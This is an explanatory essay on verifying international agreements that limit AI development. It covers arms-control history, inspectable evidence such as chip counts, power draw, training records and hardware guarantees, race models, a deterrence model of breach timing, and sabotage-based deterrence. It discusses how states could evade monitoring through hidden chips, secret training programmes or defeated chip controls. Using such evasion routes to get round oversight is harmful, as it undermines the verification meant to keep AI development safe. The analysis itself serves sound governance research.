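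According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very large arms races, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending a better inspection system would have saved. Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare and note that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. They conjecture that agreements became more common because satellites and intercepted communications made it easier to monitor a rival without its help.

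### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to control

Almost every military technology has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two things matter: how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. If the technology is deeply integrated, closer access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The paper examines 24 technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed character over time.

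| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States often reached agreements, relying on spying or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States reached some agreements, either narrow ones or ones with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. States reached almost no agreements. |

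Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the dead zone for arms control. The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons illustrate the difficulty. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned systems, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans called the shuttle civilian but struggled to prove it. A 1984 report to Congress said that disclosing information to verify a ban could create an unacceptable risk.

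Nuclear power plants are also hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons programme, yet most states admit inspectors. An enrichment plant is separate from other industries and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but it also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow and reduce the incentive to attack.

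Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the missile talks of the early 1970s, after similar talks had failed in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets. Military missiles had moved into hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open launch pads. This matters for AI because, if Vaynman and Volpe are right, states can make verification easier by changing how they build and deploy a technology, without waiting for better ways to spy.

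### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. This is an extrapolation, since their study excludes technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve its performance, as AI usually does. But their criteria support the placement if the aim is to limit military AI. The same model file can serve a hospital or an army. Developers train civilian and military models with the same methods and run them on similar machines, and converting one to the other may take little more than new instructions or some additional training. AI is also spreading through most industries and military functions, and another copy costs almost nothing to make.

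Under a limit on all large training runs, inspectors would not have to determine what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell tanks from tractors by banning all mechanised vehicles, but only by giving up the vehicles' civilian value. A cap on training would sacrifice much less civilian value if it affected only a handful of the largest projects.

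Those projects need many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and large buildings, so the hardware is fairly easy to find. The work inside is harder to identify. From outside, a data centre training a new model may look much like one answering customers' questions, and the same building may hold trade secrets and military work. The largest training sites therefore lie between the dead zone and nuclear plants. Governments could move them closer to the nuclear case by keeping large training runs in dedicated facilities, away from other sensitive work.

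### What inspectors could examine

Two technical reports set out the options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the tasks of locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and showing that evaluation results are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers verification through mechanisms on the chip, equipment elsewhere in the data centre, and people, including whistleblowers. The table applies the trade-off to six things an inspector might ask to see.

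| Evidence | What it can prove | What it exposes | What could limit the exposure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most computing that declared sites can do | Total capacity and possible targets | Neutral inspectors, a confidential register | People can count chips now; a trusted international register is a proposal |
| Data-centre power | Whether activity fits the declared chips | When and how hard a site is working | Reporting only breaches of a limit | Meters work now; using them to identify the type of work is less certain |
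| Training records | What the chips were doing | Data, methods and plans | Cryptographic fingerprints, re-running samples on a sealed machine | Fingerprints work now; a full system that rivals trust is a proposal |
| Model weights | Whether two copies of a model are the same | The whole model, if anyone copies them | Comparing fingerprints | Comparison works now; proving which model a distant chip is running needs trusted hardware |
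| Algorithms | How much capability a given amount of computing can produce | Methods that a rival can use at once | Automated checks that report only a result | No general method |
| Evaluation results | Some of what a model can do | Weaknesses, military uses and who is ahead | A neutral tester that reports only pass or fail | Testing works now; proving its authenticity to a rival is a proposal |

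Chip counts matter because the number of chips a state has limits how fast it can train a model. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and a site has 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. The site would need about 290 days to reach the cap, so a count alone can rule out a quick violation there. The count doesn't cover undeclared chips elsewhere, and it gives the rival a fairly good estimate of the country's capacity to race.

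Inspectors can check the chip count against the site's electricity use. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 10,000 chips should draw no more than about 15 megawatts. If it draws 25, the owner needs to explain the extra 10. Low consumption is weaker evidence, because the missing chips may be idle or running somewhere else.

Training records can show what the chips were doing. A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, which is a short code calculated from their contents. The code reveals practically nothing about those contents, but it changes if they do, so the developer cannot later rewrite the records undetected. An inspector can then choose parts of the run at random and repeat them on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match the records. If 2 percent of the recorded segments were false, checking 150 segments would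 have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, this would mean repeating 1.5 percent of the work.

Re-running part of a training run only tests the records that the developer hands over. Inspectors also need to know that the recorded work accounts for all the time the chips were running, so records and chip counts are much stronger evidence together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes partial re-running and devices that tap the network inside a data centre. A tap could show whether thousands of chips are exchanging data as large training runs usually require, but it might also expose confidential traffic to the inspector.

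In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed machine. This cryptographic method proves that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so the method suits small checks better than an entire frontier training run.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors rarely need to see them. A matching fingerprint of the weights is enough to prove that the model in use is the one that passed a test, although it doesn't show that the test was sound.

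Algorithms are the hardest item to inspect safely, because an inspector can memorize a good idea and take it home. If the idea halves the computing needed to train a model, it is worth as much to the rival as doubling its chips. But leaving algorithms out of inspections weakens a cap. With that same saving, the site in the earlier example could train in 145 days a model that used to take 290. Negotiators could lower the cap as methods improve, but they could not tell how far to lower it without some of the information they had agreed not to share.

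Governments care about what a model can do, and evaluations come closest to measuring that. They are better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, since better instructions or a little more training may bring out something the test missed. A developer could also submit a weaker model, so inspectors must separately verify that they are testing the right one. A rival may learn from the results which military uses are feasible.

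A cap on computing is easier to verify than a limit on capability. Chip counts, power readings and spot checks can help verify a cap without revealing a model or its methods. Verifying a limit on capability requires evaluations, and perhaps access to algorithms, which reveal much more.

### Neutral inspectors and trusted chips

In principle, a third party could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must trust the third party to report violations and not to pass what it learns to their rival. The CIA's penetration of the Iraq inspections shows how that trust can fail. An AI inspector would also be an unusually attractive target for spies, because a small file can contain a whole model.

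A machine could do some of the same work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes adding a guarantee processor to each AI chip. The processor would report what the chip had done in a way others could verify, and could stop it from breaking agreed rules. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, it could show whether a state was complying with the treaty without revealing anything else.

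Chip makers already sell parts of this technology, including security modules and tamper-resistant designs, mostly for commercial purposes. Aarne and Petrie doubt that these are good enough for rival states, because manufacturers rush their products to market and design them to resist weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence service. They think a basic version of their system could expand fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer.

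More fundamentally, each state has to trust the chip. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in hardware might be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their answers differed. The blocs would still need a casing they both trusted to protect the part that compares the answers, which they might get by placing one bloc's casing inside the other's.

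Inspectors would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie propose extensive testing of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The chance falls to about 10 percent for 100 devices and 0.1 percent for a single device. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a large secret training project than a theft, since one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. The plan includes other safeguards, such as tamper-evident packaging and random allocation of chips to customers, but it has to deal with chips made before the system existed.

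### When knowing more makes a race worse

Inspection can also reveal how far a rival has progressed. That knowledge may change how recklessly both sides behave, even if neither learns anything it can copy or attack.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When μ is large, capability matters more to winning than skimping on safety does.

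The effect of information is easiest to see with two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower stops competing when these are equal, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent with a lead of 0.2 and 40 percent with a lead of 0.6.

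The table uses the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to compare the average risk of disaster for two teams.

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

It is always safest for teams to know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If they already know their own, learning the rival's increases the danger in most of these examples, but reduces it when both enmity and μ are low. When teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams that cut corners, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When they know both, the danger comes from teams that are close in capability. As μ grows, both situations become rarer, but the chance that both teams are weak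 falls faster, so knowing both capabilities is more dangerous when μ is large.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) considers two states with the same choices and payoffs, but a higher score only makes victory more likely. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20.

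When states know only their own capability, or neither state's, greater decisiveness always raises the risk unless the risk is zero. When both capabilities are public, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that the risk is higher in a completely decisive race than in one decided by luck. They also find that a state's knowledge of its own capability never makes the race safer. Knowing the rival's capability as well lowers the risk if the two states turn out to be far apart in capability, but raises it if they turn out to be close.

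In their illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information if m is below 6 and more dangerous if m is above 6. The difference can be small. In a completely decisive race with those values, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49 percent with either public or private information. If μ is 3 instead, the risk is 27 percent with public information and 13 percent with private.

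The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are suggestive at best. The United States hurried its own satellite programme after the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that a close rival had just moved ahead. In the missile race of the same period, the harm came from secrecy. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built 40 missiles before learning in 1961 that its rival had 4. These cases show governments speeding up in response to what they believed about a rival, but they provide much less evidence on whether anyone took greater risks with safety, as the model predicts.

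The result also depends on the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices affect the risk too, each state invests less in safety because its rival shares the benefit. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, both contribute equally to safety, and enmity is 0.9, each chooses 55 percent of the safety level it would have chosen under the original assumption, provided that level was below the maximum. Governments that share responsibility for avoiding a disaster may each leave too much of the work to the other.

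Neither model includes an agreement, so the states are free to cut safety as soon as they learn that the race is close. Under an agreement with good verification, a state could not do this without being detected or openly withdrawing. The risk is greatest before the limits take effect, when two governments could learn from an exchange of test results that they are almost level while both are still free to cut safety.

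A government can learn that its rival is holding back without learning how capable the rival is. A report that no training run exceeded the cap reveals little about who is ahead. A chip count reveals more, and a full set of evaluation results reveals the most of the three. If the race is close and a small lead could decide it, negotiators have good reason to start with the report on the cap and leave the evaluation results until later.

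## How quickly a breach must be found and answered

Evidence that a rival has broken an agreement helps the victim only if it arrives in time. Suppose a rival that secretly resumes racing would overtake the victim after eight months. If inspectors find the breach after three months, the victim has five months to restart its own programme. If they find it after ten, the victim has already lost its lead. A rival that expects to be caught that late has little reason to fear inspectors, however reliable they are.

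In 1989, American officials assessing how to verify limits on Soviet nuclear weapons treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered militarily, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the same idea to AI in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper of November 2026. He calculates the response window, the time a state has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive, and asks how much monitoring a window of that length requires.

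### The proposal behind the model

Gan's test case is Plan A, from *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

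Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is slightly more cautious, concluding that verifying rules for data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort and purpose-built hardware.

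A government could also cheat without hiding chips, by leaving them where the auditors expect them and putting them back to work on forbidden research. It would then have its full computing power from the first day, so the response window would be much shorter than a decade. Gan models this kind of breach.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and the copying closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as it has less left to copy.

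If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up ln(1 + u)/δ months after the leader stops, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying is initially about four times as fast as the follower's own research, the leader stays ahead for about twice its lead in months.

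The six- and twelve-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group judged that the American lead over China was four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan infers from these judgments, not from direct measurement, that copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

### The least monitoring that deters

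Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1, apart from any strategic power, and full control over advanced AI at 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half of that control. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
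- R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race. Now suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. If a finding comes within the window, the victim restarts and both countries get P. Otherwise the violator gets T. The chance that inspectors find nothing in time is e^(−mw), so a country does at least as well by complying if

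R ≥ e^(−mw) T + (1 − e^(−mw)) P.

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breach:

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] / w.

In the example, ln(2.2/1.5) is 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would have a 32 percent chance of doing so within the window. That chance is enough to deter a breach because a successful one leaves the violator 0.7 better off than compliance, while one found in time leaves it 1.5 worse off.

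Each country must also gain more from mutual restraint than it loses to monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times the monthly rate of findings. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a mutual race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can work at the start of the pause because the minimum rate is then 0.032, which reduces each country's payoff by only about 0.86.

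### Why 32 percent may be too low

At the exact minimum level of monitoring, a country gains nothing by cheating only if it is certain that its rival will comply, and any doubt makes racing the better choice. More monitoring turns the game into a stag hunt. With 0.04 findings a month, the expected payoff from cheating on a compliant rival falls from 3.2 to 2.36, which is less than the 2.5 from complying. Complying is then the better choice if a country is at least 64 percent confident that its rival will comply too. Gan notes that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have accepted the agreement.

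A government may also care more about preventing a breach than about making it unprofitable on average. At the minimum, a breach still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. A rival might take that chance if it values control more than the model assumes, or believes it can hide its programme better than others could.

To reduce the chance of a successful breach to 10 percent, the countries would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month. That would cost each of them about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. Even if they spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, inspectors would have only a 49 percent chance of finding a breach in time. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent before the countries could afford a 90 percent chance of finding one in time.

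### Whether the victim would restart the race

Deterrence also requires the victim to prefer restarting to waiting, so P must be higher than S. In the example, restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but adds 0.6 in costs and 0.2 in expected losses from the greater danger to survival. Restarting is therefore better by 0.4, so the threat is credible.

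If a race is dangerous enough, S exceeds P and the game becomes chicken. The violator can then expect its victim to wait even after discovering the breach, so no amount of monitoring will deter it. Gan finds this result when he replaces the example's risks with those from his simulation of AI development, in which a mutual race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause has a 2.3 percent chance. At first, the leader would rather wait than restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, however, the agreement needs more monitoring than the countries will pay for.

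Gan also tries a lower danger, in which a mutual race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart the race is then credible from the beginning, but the agreement is worth so little that the countries would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. Greater danger gives countries more reason to sign, but it can also make them unwilling to answer a breach by racing.

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project worries that a long pause would leave a great deal of unused computing power, which could cause a very rapid takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It therefore also proposes mutually assured compute destruction, so that neither side could rely on keeping that power after a breakdown. This could slow a violator, but only after the victim had discovered the breach and decided to act.

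A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that governments would hesitate to sign an agreement under which an unresolved dispute could destroy much of their economies. It argues that they would first need procedures for resolving disagreements. Without intermediate steps, a government that found a small violation would have to either ignore it or start an exchange that would destroy its own data centres too, so its rival might reasonably expect it to ignore the violation.

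### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, both countries keep installing chips during the pause. He assumes computing power doubles every six months, so each country has sixteen times as much after two years. Because research has diminishing returns to computing power, research capacity grows only fourfold. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but the later a secret programme starts, the faster it can close that gap.

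| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A mutual race is worth 1.0, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile by month 24. Dividing 0.383 by the highest rate of monitoring that keeps the agreement worth at least as much as a race gives the exact limit, a window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breach after that date, but the monitoring required would make the agreement worth less than a race.

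A fixed standard for detection can therefore become useless during a pause. A promise to find any breach within a year may be adequate on the first day. But a follower that cheats by starting a secret programme in month 12 will catch up in less than nine months, possibly before inspectors find the breach. Comparing the two countries' most advanced systems would not reveal this change, because neither system has improved.

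The next table shows how changes to the agreement affect the last month in which it is worthwhile. Gan assumes a 36-month pause.

| Change | Shortest catch-up time that still allows agreement | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
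| The victim needs one month to restart | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| The victim needs two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the risk during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. When he applies that reduction to the example's 10 percent risk, R rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and the countries are willing to pay for more monitoring. The benefit remains unless verifying the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

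If monitoring costs half the original amount, month 31.8 is instead when the model stops applying, because a violator would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs double, each country will pay for only 0.028 findings a month, which is below the 0.032 needed on the first day.

A pause of a year or two could still be valuable. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a mutual race to 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause and 7 percent with a 24-month pause. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes its AI development. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month pause reduces the risk only from 99 to 79 percent.

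Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than any of the periods in the table. It would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a detection standard that became stricter each year. An open-ended halt would face the same difficulty, with no scheduled restart to limit it. Barnett and Abeyta propose such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to last until development could proceed without catastrophic risks. They would restrict the scale of training and also dangerous research, which could slow the discovery of better algorithms. The window would still shrink if the countries' usable computing power kept growing.

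### Rivals that are nearly level

A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches a paused leader, but one that relies on its own research does not. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, Gan finds it can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country will pay for. An agreement could begin only if monitoring were cheaper. At half the original cost, for example, the countries could accept a window as short as 3.45 months.

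If the rivals are also equal in capability, a secret programme puts the violator ahead immediately. The time the victim has to respond then depends on how large a lead would make recovery impossible. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement never becomes worthwhile at the original cost. If the decisive lead is twelve months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4.

Plan A would move the United States and China towards this case. Both would raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate, and the resulting systems would be available to everyone. Alexander argues that China would find this attractive because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But the tie would also leave both countries less time to answer a breach.

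### How far the dates can be trusted

Gan says the dates follow from inputs he chose and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He has no evidence for the values that governments place on survival and control, and the dates depend heavily on those values. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the agreement would last only until about month 11, and if it were worth 3, until about month 30. If it were worth 2, T and R would be equal, and neither country would gain by cheating on a compliant rival.

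The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. But the leader's computing power grows too. If a breach becomes decisive once the leader has made as much progress as it would in the first 12 months of an unrestricted race, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's. The last point at which the agreement is worthwhile then falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

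The cost of monitoring includes money and other resources, but not the harm from secrets that inspectors may expose. Coe and Vaynman regard that exposure as a central obstacle to arms control. If it reduces each country's gain in the example by a fixed 0.3, the gain available to cover monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the agreement lasts only until month 12. If more intensive monitoring exposed more secrets, the agreement would end sooner.

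Gan's assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive may also make a breach look more attractive than it is. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does not win the race. Even if the leader waits for the full 36 months, it reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and the follower has nothing to copy once it is ahead. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if it can use it before the leader recovers, perhaps to disable the leader's programme.

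The model's pause also begins earlier than Plan A's. Gan freezes the leader when AI can fully automate software engineering, while Plan A's pause starts when AI matches top human experts. In his calibration, research at that later stage is ten times as fast for the same computing power. A violator could therefore gain a lead faster than in the main example, unless Plan A's controls kept it from using most of its chips.

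Several inputs come from the same organisation that designed Plan A, so the model does not test the plan against independent estimates. Gan also leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. He used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and states that he checked all the results. The formulas for deterrence and payment are easy to check by hand, but the catch-up times need independent replication. The dates are less certain than the general result that a later breach closes the gap between two paused countries in less time, if that gap stays fixed while their usable computing power grows.

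### Monitoring alone or limits built into chips

Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements based on verification from agreements whose rules the chips themselves enforce. With verification alone, a government can return its chips to forbidden work at any time and hope to gain a useful lead before anyone responds. If the chips enforce the rules, it must first defeat the controls or find chips that lack them.

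Suppose inspectors discover a breach five months after it begins, counting any time spent defeating the controls, and the victim needs another month to restart. Either country needs four months to defeat the controls on its own chips.

| Type of agreement | Violator starts racing | Victim starts racing | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Chip limits that the victim can lift after a finding | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 months |
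| Chip limits that the victim must also defeat | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 months |
| Chip limits that either country can lift, with an immediate public signal | Month 0 | Month 1 | 1 month |

A limit that binds both countries equally may therefore give the victim no protection. If the rival must approve any change to the rules, the victim will remain bound by the limit when it most needs to restart. In the last row, either country can leave at any time, but not secretly unless it defeats the controls. The chips need only send a signal when their owner lifts the limit, so that the other country can lift its own.

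Hardware limits could also extend the life of an agreement in Gan's example. The agreement would last until about month 26 instead of month 18.9 if a violator needed two months to defeat the limits, inspectors could detect the attempt as easily as the forbidden research, and the victim could restart at once. Growth in computing power would matter less, because a violator could not quickly use the chips it had added during the pause.

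This advantage depends on how many chips remain outside the system. In Gan's formulas, a rival with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to close a six-month gap without copying. A secret programme with a fixed 1.5 percent of that power would need about 41 months. Inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a breach would have about a 13 percent chance of catching the larger programme before it closes the gap and about a 73 percent chance of catching the smaller one, provided the smaller one is no harder to find.

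The smaller programme would probably be harder to find, since it would use less electricity and fewer people and could operate away from the declared data centres. A flaw in the controls could be worse, because it might give the violator secret use of most of its declared chips at once. Aarne and Petrie focus on detecting such attacks and assume that retaliation can deter those that inspectors can detect. That assumption holds only if the victim can lift its own limits, restart its programme and recover before the violator's lead becomes decisive.

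## Sabotage and threats in place of an agreement

A state might also hold back because it expects its rivals to disable any project that threatens them. This is deterrence, which means discouraging an action by threatening to thwart or punish it. Deterrence requires no treaty, so it is the main alternative to negotiated restraint. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of it called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

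### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Like Katzke and Futerman, they start from the threat that one state's superintelligence would pose to its rivals, whether or not that state kept control of it. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that a state that expected this would not bid for dominance.

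The argument requires that rivals can see such a bid coming, can disrupt it and will choose to do so, and that the conflict stays limited. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives rough probabilities for a similar chain of events in which China sabotages a United States that is ahead. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgments, but they illustrate that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is likely. If each step had an 80 percent chance, the chance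 of all three would still be only 51 percent.

### Seeing a bid for dominance

Nuclear deterrence has a clear threshold because a state can own missiles for decades, but a launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such threshold. A state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It might also hide a project underground or spread it across many sites.

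Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a threshold they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this threshold comes too late. AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, and a company could turn systems that do permitted programming into automated researchers with little warning. Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government relying on spies knows even less.

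Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. The data centres involved are too large and hot for developers to put underground easily. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and this seems to deter rivals even though the generals haven't specified how destructive the attack would have to be.

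A vague red line is harder to avoid crossing in AI development than in attacks on power grids. A state doesn't disable another country's grid in the ordinary course of business, so it can stay well clear of the line. But an AI company might approach recursive self-improvement just by improving its product. Its government could then cross a rival's threshold without intending to, and the rival could mistake commercial progress for a bid for dominance.

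MAIM also depends on AI progressing at a moderate speed. Delaney notes that a very rapid takeoff might give China no warning, while a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a slow and uneven path, with no single moment at which a rival should attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. If Mazarr is right, deterrence by sabotage is less necessary, but governments may not know which forecast is right until late in the race. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), traces much of the danger to this long period of ambiguity, which makes miscalculation more likely.

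### Stopping the project

Rivals could attack each other's AI projects with anything from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja think today's leading projects are exposed to all of these, because they depend on concentrated hardware, fragile supply chains and companies with poor security. Protecting the projects would take time and slow their owners down.

MIRI doubts that an attack would do more than delay a project. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can return to one if sabotage ruins the latest. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. In the tabletop exercises the essay draws on, sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped either, though the sample was small.

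Whether a delay deters depends on what the racing state loses by trying. Let M be its payoff if rivals disable its project, and d the probability that they do. If nobody interferes, racing is worth T and restraint is worth R. Restraint is then at least as good as racing if

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − M).

| Situation | T | R | M | Chance of disruption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage leaves the racer worse off | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 38% |
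| Sabotage costs it only what restraint would have | 6.6 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Larger prize | 20 | 6 | 5 | 93% |
| Larger prize, with heavy punishment | 20 | 6 | −10 | 47% |

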